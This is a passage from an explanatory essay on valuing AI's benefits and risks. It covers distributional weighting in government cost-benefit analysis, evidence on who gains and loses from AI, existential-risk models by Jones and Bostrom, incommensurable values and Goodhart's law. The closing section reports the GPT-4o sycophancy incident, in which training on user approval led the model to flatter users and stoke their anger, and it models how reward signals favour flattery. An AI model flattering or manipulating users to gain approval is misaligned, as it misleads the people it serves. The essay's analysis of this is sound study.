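Amartya Sen, another economist, traced the difficulty to how little information Arrow's framework allows. A ranking shows that Ben prefers no AI to system P, but not that he would be left with almost nothing, or that he was worse off than Ann to begin with. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels on her own scale doesn't remove the difficulty unless we can also compare people with one another. We can use maximin if we can compare how well off people are, and the utilitarian sum if we can compare the size of their gains and losses.

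Some economists doubt that anyone can make these comparisons. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, accepts that a person generally benefits less from each extra dollar as she grows richer. But the data that establish this would fit equally well if we multiplied the benefit we assign to each of her dollars by ten, so they can't show whether a dollar benefits her more than someone else.

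This objection is a serious one against treating +0.010 and −0.025 as measurements. It is less convincing as a reason to count dollars equally. Anyone who approves a change because it makes a consultant and a call-centre worker $500 richer in total has also decided how much each person's dollar matters. Most people would find it hard to believe that $500 means as little to the call-centre worker as to the consultant. Officials who refused to compare people at all would be left with the Pareto test and could approve almost nothing.

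### Weights in official practice

Governments can make the comparison with distributional weights, which multiply each group's gains and losses by a number that depends on its income. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guide to judging public spending and regulation, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households. The exponent determines how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, and an exponent of 1 corresponds to the logarithm used above. If the national median were $50,000, the consultant's weight would be 0.41 and the worker's 3.29:

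$1,000 × 0.41 − $500 × 3.29 ≈ −$1,240

Officials don't have to use weights, but those who do must show the weighted result beside the unweighted one. A minister would then see both +$500 and −$1,240. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the 2026 edition for encouraging weighting more strongly where it is relevant. HM Treasury counts only effects on people living in the United Kingdom, so if a British company replaced a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the workers' losses would not be counted.

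The United States briefly adopted almost the same method. In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, which encouraged them to use weights. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not* (Viscusi, 2024) sets out the formula, which is equivalent to the British one with an exponent of 1.4.

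In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the new version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so the next month and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). Cordes confirmed in February 2026 that the government had gone back to the 2003 text. In November 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) publicized a proposal by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant to exempt rules on taxes and benefits from the required analysis, because it gives little useful guidance on them. When every dollar counts equally, moving $500 from one person to another produces a net gain of zero, whoever the two people are.

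The outside experts OMB had asked to review its draft were also an obstacle. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that they mostly thought the changes to distributional analysis ill-advised. Viscusi, one of the reviewers, argued that neither economists nor the public agree on the weights, and that analysts already favour poorer people in a less visible way. Agencies put the same value on preventing a death whoever is at risk, although richer people will pay more for safety. For workers at the tenth percentile of income, this common value is 1.9 times what their own choices imply, so an agency that also applied weights would favour them twice. To address this, OMB assumed in the final version that the two effects cancel out for risks of death, which Viscusi considers unsupported.

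The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weights because they make a recorded dollar stand for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) supports weights for this purpose only. It recommends against using them to express a further preference for a more equal distribution of welfare itself, which a prioritarian would want.

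The exact exponent often matters less than the debate suggests. The British government has used 1.3 for weights and, as Cordes notes, 1.0 for discounting future benefits. For the consultant and the worker, any exponent above about 0.43 turns the gain into a loss. But the choice could decide closer cases. If the worker lost $110 instead of $500, the British formula would show a small net gain and the American one a small net loss.

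Cordes prefers that analysts report the total and its distribution separately and leave the weighting to politicians, but he would accept weighted figures if the unweighted ones came first. HM Treasury requires something close to this. It seems the best arrangement, because readers who reject the weights can ignore the weighted figures, and other readers can see how much difference the weights make.

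### Who gains and who loses from AI

In the survey behind the $172 billion estimate, some groups of users valued AI more than others. After allowing for other characteristics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median valuation was $9.40 a month higher for men than for women, and $19.40 higher for Asian users. The gap between regular and infrequent users was $36.90. Having a degree or living in a city made no measurable difference.

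As mentioned earlier, valuations are only weakly linked to income. If rich and poor users would ask for the same amount to give up AI, distributional weights would make the total benefit larger. For example, if two users each value AI at $100 a month, and one has half the median income and the other has double, the unweighted total is $200. The British weights raise it to about $287 because the poorer user's $100 represents a larger gain in wellbeing.

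Among Americans aged 18 to 64, 44% didn't use generative AI, and the proportion worldwide is far higher. A farmer with no internet connection may be exactly as well off as he would have been without AI, so his case doesn't count against AI under the Pareto test. But he doesn't benefit either, and a prioritarian would care a good deal whether AI reached him. People without access do lose when they compete with people who have it, as when a small shop loses customers to a chain that uses AI to cut its prices.

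There is some evidence of such a divide between firms. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, describes a study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States. The study found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, but medium and large firms got most of the benefit, and small firms showed no statistically significant effect.

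The least experienced workers often gain the most from AI on a given task. In the customer support study mentioned earlier, novice and less skilled agents resolved about 34% more issues an hour with AI, while the most experienced improved little. But an agent who resolves more issues isn't necessarily paid more. Rinehart adds that chatbots saved workers an average of 2.8% of their time in the Danish study that found no effect on earnings.

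Workers may gain even when their share of income falls, if the economy grows enough. Suppose they receive $60 of every $100 an economy produces. If AI raises output to $130 and cuts their share from 60% to 50%, they receive $65, about 8% more than before. Owners of capital go from $40 to $65, a rise of 62.5%. The change passes the Pareto test if every worker shares in the gain, even though owners gain far more than workers.

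The best-documented group that may actually have lost from AI is young people starting work in jobs that AI can do. Rinehart calls *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, arguably the strongest study of them. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. The decline among young workers was in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, not in jobs where they use it mainly as an aid.

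Other researchers looked for such an effect and did not find it. Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale examined the data behind the official monthly employment figures and reported in May 2026 that there was no strong evidence of an impact yet. If AI were displacing many workers, one would expect an unusual increase in people changing occupations, but earlier work at the Budget Lab had found none.

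The economist Jed Kolko attributes much of the disagreement to how researchers measure exposure to AI. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Software companies, for example, may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, and the decline remained. This only partly answers the objection, because a firm that had hired too many programmers might stop recruiting junior ones while its other departments kept hiring as usual.

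The Budget Lab's evidence has a gap too, because a graduate who never gets a first job has no occupation to leave and so wouldn't appear in a count of people changing occupations. Rinehart suggests another way AI could harm her. Applicants now use it to send out far more applications, so employers find it harder to tell who is serious, and beginners have no track record to set them apart. If this is right, comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs would understate the damage, because applicants for both would suffer.

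Rinehart concludes that the evidence doesn't support fears of greater inequality. That fairly describes what researchers had established by June 2026, but it is weak evidence that few people are losing out, since Rinehart also says the official statistics were not designed to show how AI changes work.

Even a few losers could matter a great deal. Suppose a graduate who would have earned $50,000 a year earns $30,000 because AI has taken the job she trained for. At the median valuation, a typical AI user gains a surplus of about $138 a year, so it takes 145 users to match her $20,000 loss in money. If those users also earn $50,000 and wellbeing follows the logarithm of income, it takes about 185 to match her loss in wellbeing. AI has more than enough users to outweigh a few thousand such losses in a utilitarian sum, but the graduates are still worse off unless someone compensates them.

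### Finding the losers

To identify who loses, researchers would need to follow the same people over several years and record how they and their employers use AI, along with their pay, hours, job changes and wellbeing. As Rinehart notes, the statistics often show whether someone has a job but not whether AI has changed what she does in it. Rinehart favours linking university records, state workforce data and job postings, an approach developed by the economist Julia Lane. This would help include people who finish their training but never find the work they trained for.

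Researchers need data on individuals, not just averages for an occupation. If half of all translators earn $5,000 more because of AI and half earn $5,000 less, a study of average pay would find no effect. Researchers would also need to know each person's income before the change, because the weights depend on it. Viscusi proposes that all US agencies report effects for the same set of income groups, which would let readers compare policies and make it harder for an agency to choose the groups that suit it.

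The person who first receives a gain or loss may not be the one who ends up with it. Cordes gives the example of a rule that makes companies cut carbon emissions. The companies pay at first, but may pass the cost on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. Similarly, when a firm saves money by using AI, the benefit may go to its shareholders, its remaining staff or its customers. Finding out which requires data on profits, pay and prices together.

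Most importantly, researchers would have to add up all of AI's effects on each person. Suppose 1,000 people each gain $300 a year as users of AI, and 200 people each lose $250 a year in pay. If all 200 are also users, each is $50 better off overall and nobody has lost. If none of them uses AI, 200 people are worse off. A survey of users and a separate study of wages would produce the same two totals in both cases, so they could not show whether AI had passed the Pareto test.

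## Counting catastrophic risk and the long-term future

Even a perfect record of AI's effects on every person would leave out disasters that haven't happened yet. Some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people will pursue goals nobody intended, or that someone will use AI to design a weapon that kills millions. They call a danger existential if it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

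Economists usually combine a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster by calculating the expected value:

expected value = the sum, over every possible outcome, of (probability × value)

Americans gain $172 billion a year as users of AI, or about $500 per person. US agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of death is valued as a $500 loss. If AI carried a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing everyone, the expected loss would cancel the whole gain. A few safe years wouldn't be enough to rule out so small a risk, so we can't tell from AI's present benefits alone whether it is beneficial overall.

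### How much risk faster growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10% (g) and carries a 1% chance (δ) of killing everyone. If humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption permanently.

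Jones sets the wellbeing of the dead at zero and that of an average American today at v = 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, then:

expected wellbeing = e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

The first term is the chance of surviving T years, and the second is how well off the survivors are. One more year of AI adds 0.1 to wellbeing but puts 1% of existing wellbeing at risk. At the start that is 1% of 6, or 0.06, so the year is worth the risk. But people have more to lose as they grow richer, and once wellbeing reaches 10 the expected loss equals the gain. Society should therefore stop after:

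T = 1/δ − v/g = 100 − 60 = 40 years

By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and there is a 33% chance that everyone has died. Expected wellbeing has risen from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, so under the formula a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking for an improvement of about 12%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the formula gives T = −10, meaning society should never start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

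The result also depends on γ (gamma), the exponent in the distributional weights described earlier. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster, and γ = 1 is the logarithmic case. With γ = 2, wellbeing in the model becomes 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Doubling consumption then raises wellbeing from 6 to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. At a 1% yearly risk, society should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

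In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for three possible benefits.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
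| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of a death rate of 1%, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of it today. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67 years. A 25% chance of losing everything lowers the expected value back to 50, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of up to 25%.

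Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because in the logarithmic case (γ = 1) people should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited consumption. The British government uses a γ of 1.3 in its distributional weights, which compare rich and poor households. Applied to extinction risk, that value would make a risk of about 15% acceptable for 10% growth, three times the figure for γ = 2.

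Poorer people have more reason to accept a risk of extinction. In the logarithmic version of the simpler model, an average American should refuse a 2% yearly risk, but someone who consumes a quarter as much should accept it for about four years. They can't choose separately, because extinction would kill them both and nobody could compensate them.

### Probabilities from experts

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction from past frequencies, so researchers ask people to estimate it, most simply through a survey. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered one version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used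 four versions, and the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other.

An analyst who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because it gives each estimate equal weight in the expected value. With γ = 2 and no gain in health, Jones's limit is 4.9%. The median researcher is almost exactly at this limit, while the mean is more than three times as high. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%, well above both. The comparison is rough, because the researchers' estimates also cover outcomes in which people survive but lose control.

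A forecasting tournament gives people reasons to be accurate and time to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute held one in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the institute, that the experts put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. They did about equally well, so their record so far gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

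Researchers can also ask for conditional forecasts, which separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

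| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

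Some groups disagree even more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Before a public event at Harvard on the subject, the median audience member chose the 40% to 60% range on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and researchers who answer surveys about AI risk may be too, to a lesser degree.

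The answer also depends on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, or about 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

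The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside the others. By the consumer surplus estimate, Americans gain more than $100 billion from AI in a year. Putting 21.5% into Jones's formula as a chance of extinction would therefore be a serious mistake. Saeri and colleagues also warn against treating the 24 estimates as independent risks, since one disaster could belong to several categories.

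Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This argument is about where attention should go and would hold whether the true risk were 0.1% or 10%. But the decision to adopt AI can depend on which risk estimate is used. With γ = 2 and no gain in health, adoption would be justified under the superforecasters' estimate but not under the worried group's.

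### What safety is worth

Even if society is going to develop AI, it can spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

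The main example assumes a 1% chance of extinction ten years from now. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In the March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them. Jones concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people care nothing for future generations.

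However, the figures in the main example are inconsistent. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. Cutting the chance of death by a third of a percentage point is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he calculates the cost. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent would bring about 40 cents of benefit, so a society that cared only about people now alive should spend nothing.

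The right amount to spend on safety depends on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each person $8,500. It would pay for itself if it cut each person's chance of death by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under the main example's assumptions, it would achieve less than half that reduction. But those assumptions are guesses, and the first few billion dollars might well do far more good per dollar than average.

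Caring about future people would also change the answer. Jones considers adding one future generation as large as today's population, which triples the value of what extinction would destroy. The first dollar spent would then yield about $1.20 of benefit, so some spending would be worthwhile.

### People who don't exist yet

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, since either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse. One reason is that extinction would also prevent future generations from being born.

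How much this matters depends on how one compares populations of different sizes. Suppose AI could lead either to 10 billion people with an average wellbeing of 8 or to 30 billion with an average of 4. Someone who cares about total wellbeing would choose the larger population, because its total is 120 billion rather than 80 billion, while someone who cares about the average would choose the smaller one.

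Both views have awkward consequences. The total view implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The average view implies that it is bad to add a happy person to a world where everyone else is slightly happier. If later generations would have been about as happy as earlier ones, the average view also gives little reason to prevent extinction beyond the harm to those who die.

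Analysts who count future people usually discount what happens to them:

weight today = 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 200 years counts for about 1/370 of a death today. At 1% it counts for about 1/7. Discounting makes sense for money, because people can invest it and it will probably matter less to richer descendants. Neither reason shows that a death matters less because it happens later, and many philosophers think it doesn't. But without discounting, the future could outweigh the present so heavily that people today would have to give up almost everything for it. A common compromise is to discount only for the chance that future people won't exist.

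Longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do, accept much of this imbalance. Jones cites Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who emphasise that trillions of people may live in the future. If there could be 8 trillion, a thousand for each person alive today, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 present lives and 8 million future ones in expectation. On these numbers, whether AI is beneficial depends almost entirely on how it affects the chance of extinction, and hardly at all on its effects on tutoring or wages.

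In Jones's model, longtermists should accept less risk from AI if it only makes people richer. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, even if consumption is unlimited. But if AI also halves the death rate, a low discount rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. In Jones's example, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight of the future by 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The future with AI is therefore worth about 11 times as much, so even a one-in-ten chance of reaching it would be enough to justify the risk. Much of the extra value comes from the faster population growth that fewer deaths allow, which someone who cared about average wellbeing would not count.

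Another objection is that tiny probabilities can dominate such sums. If the future could hold 10^30 people, a 1 in 10^18 chance of saving it would be worth a trillion lives. By this reasoning, a government should give up a programme certain to save a billion people to take that chance, even though nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 10^18 from one of 1 in 10^24. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would avoid this, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and a million separate risks could each fall below it yet together make disaster probable.

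The objection does less to weaken concern about AI risk overall, because even the sceptical group put that risk at about one in a thousand. It applies more to precise claims about how much a particular grant or law would reduce the risk.

### Superintelligence and people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays to new technology could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

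People have about 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but the limit is much lower under other assumptions. It is 33% if success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, and about 44% if they live 1,400 years but discount the future by 3% a year. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which suggests that they don't value a very long life in proportion to its length.

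A more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

delay = (1/r) × ln[initial risk × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is how quickly research reduces the risk, m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1/40, and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, society should wait about eight months when the initial risk is 20%, and a little over nine years when it is 50%. In both cases it should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die who would have lived to benefit from an earlier launch.

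Under the formula, slow progress can justify launching at a higher risk. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch immediately at a 50% risk, because most people now alive would die before the risk fell much. In Bostrom's fuller models, which include discounting and some aversion to risk, the best choice is usually to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers could test the actual system during the pause instead of guessing what it will be like.

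People would disagree about the timing, because a healthy 20-year-old could wait for decades, while those who are old, sick or poor have less time to wait and less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent". When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that its calculation is technically correct but assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Someone replied that the calculation is one part of a larger moral view. That defence is reasonable, but counting future people, whom the calculation leaves out, could reverse the result. A ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 22% of people now alive. If a thousand future people depend on humanity's survival for each person living today,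 and every life counts equally, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.022 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay.

### Precaution and keeping options open

Some people conclude that decisions about humanity's survival should not depend on multiplying such uncertain numbers. A strict precautionary rule forbids a technology that could cause an irreversible catastrophe until its developers have shown that it is safe. One version is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which applies the maximin rule to possible futures instead of to people. This requires no probabilities, which is an advantage when estimates run from 0.12% to 20%.

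Following the rule can mean giving up large benefits. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and AI might prevent many of these deaths. Humanity could also perish without advanced AI, perhaps in a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Extinction is then the worst outcome with or without advanced AI, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either option.

A milder version sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, much as a floor sets a minimum for health or autonomy. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Such a limit avoids assigning a value to extinction, but it again requires estimating a probability.

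Another approach is to avoid irreversible steps while there is still something to learn. Suppose launching a system has a 90% chance of a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 50, and testing it for a year causes a loss of 1.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 |
| Launch now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Test first, with a test that catches every danger | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
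| Test first, with a test that misses half the dangers | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 5.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Keeping options open is therefore compatible with maximizing expected value if the calculation includes the chance to learn. Someone who compared only the first two policies would launch and miss the better choice. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a model with imperfect safety tests, where the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This plan works only if developers are willing to stop when the tests go badly.

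Waiting can also close off options. Bostrom warns that a pause could push development towards less careful companies or countries, or turn into a permanent ban. If computer chips kept improving, AI might advance more suddenly when the pause ended. He thinks it is less risky for a leading developer to use its head start for extra testing, because that kind of pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so a longer delay would need rival companies, and probably rival governments, to agree.

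## Objections to relying on numbers

Some people would distrust figures such as $172 billion or 100 wellbeing-years even if the data were better. Some critics think that certain goods cannot be compared on a common scale, that people distort whatever they measure, or that scores change what people care about. Others point out that a total leaves out anything nobody has counted.

### Goods with no common scale

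Suppose a rural district could introduce an AI reading tutor. It would teach 500 young adults to read, but most of them would then leave for office jobs in the city, and the district's weaving tradition would die out. To calculate the net benefit, officials would have to value the literacy and the lost craft on the same scale. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used a short argument to show that this is sometimes impossible. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument and credits it to Ronald de Sousa. Applied to the district, it runs:

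1. Introducing the tutor is neither better nor worse than keeping the craft.
2. A slightly better tutor, which teaches 501 people, is better than one that teaches 500.
3. The slightly better tutor is still not better than keeping the craft.
4. So the original tutor and the craft are not equally good either, because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other.

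A net benefit must be positive, negative or zero. Step 1 rules out a positive or negative figure and step 4 rules out zero, so no number is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Raz's own example, a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A small improvement in the legal career doesn't seem to make it the better one.

The obvious objection to steps 1 and 3 is that one option may be better even though the officials can't tell which. Chang answers with an example. A woman tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant about how the drinks taste to her, so ignorance seems unlikely to explain her judgement.

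The philosopher John Broome and others argue instead that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Just as there may be no fact about whether a man with a certain amount of hair is bald, there may be no fact about whether the tutor is better than the craft. The difference between the two explanations matters less to the district than to philosophers. Research could remove ignorance but not vagueness or incommensurability, so under either explanation, officials who reported a precise net benefit would be inventing it.

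Raz concluded that such options can't be compared at all. Chang thinks they can, and that people have overlooked a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". She starts with a tutor that taught only two people to read. That would clearly not be worth the loss of the craft, so those options are comparable. One more reader seems too small a change to make comparable options incomparable, so adding readers one at a time must leave the options comparable even at 500. Critics object that the same reasoning would prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness, but philosophers still disagree about this.

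If the options are on a par, the district can't settle the choice by calculating for longer. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang also rejects tossing a coin, which she would allow if the options were incomparable. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she recommends committing to one option and warns that forcing a ranking on such options distorts their value. She wants AI systems to recognize these choices and hand them back to people. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimize several objectives at once can't recognize such choices. An official who asked one of these agents whether the tutor was worth the loss would therefore get a ranking even if the options were on a par.

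The best reply to Raz and Chang is that people and governments make trades of this kind every day. Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* points out that a government with sailors trapped in a sunken submarine must decide when it has spent enough trying to save them. It would still face that decision if it refused to compare lives with money. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people also consider the risk of injury and death when they choose jobs and products. If 10,000 workers would each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for $1,420, together they would accept $14.2 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average.

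This shows that people can choose, but not that they use a common scale to do it. A musician who turns down law school doesn't have to think music is the better career. The $14.2 million is also a price for small risks spread across many workers, few of whom would accept certain death for that amount.

A stronger defence of numbers is that they keep a series of choices consistent. Suppose a district replaces ten weaving workshops with the tutor because the two are on a par. A year later it replaces the tutor with nine workshops for the same reason. Each decision was defensible, but the district now has nine workshops instead of ten. Fixed weights would have prevented this, but so would sticking to the first decision, which is roughly what Broome and Chang advise.

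Parity also arises only in fairly close cases. The tutor is clearly not worth losing the craft for if it teaches two people, but it probably is if it teaches 50,000. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that Aristotle denied that money could truly measure very different goods but thought it might do so well enough for practical purposes. The same seems roughly true of measures of AI's benefits. If one system beats another by 60 points to 59.3 on an index of health, autonomy and social connection, officials should doubt that it is really better. Incommensurability gives them much less reason to doubt a large difference that holds under any reasonable choice of weights.

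### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader claim that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that aiming at a measure also corrupts the activity being measured. If a government judges schools by their test results, for example, teachers may spend the year drilling pupils for the test. The results are then a worse guide to what pupils know, and the pupils also get a worse education.

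A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose users of a chatbot click thumbs-up for useful answers, but also for flattering ones:

approval = usefulness + (2 × flattery)

Approval is a good guide to a chatbot's usefulness as long as all its answers are about equally flattering. Suppose a developer then trains the chatbot for approval, and each unit of effort can add one point of either usefulness or flattery. Ten units raise approval by 10 if spent on usefulness and by 20 if spent on flattery. Training will therefore favour flattery, although the developer never wanted any, and a high approval score will no longer show that the chatbot is useful.

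Something like this happened after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

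Developers train such models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks may not be the only cause.

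OpenAI used more than one measure, and all of them missed the model's flattery. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI judged that trial partly by the users' clicks and preferences, so a flattering model was likely to pass. None of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users seemed happy. It later called this the wrong decision.

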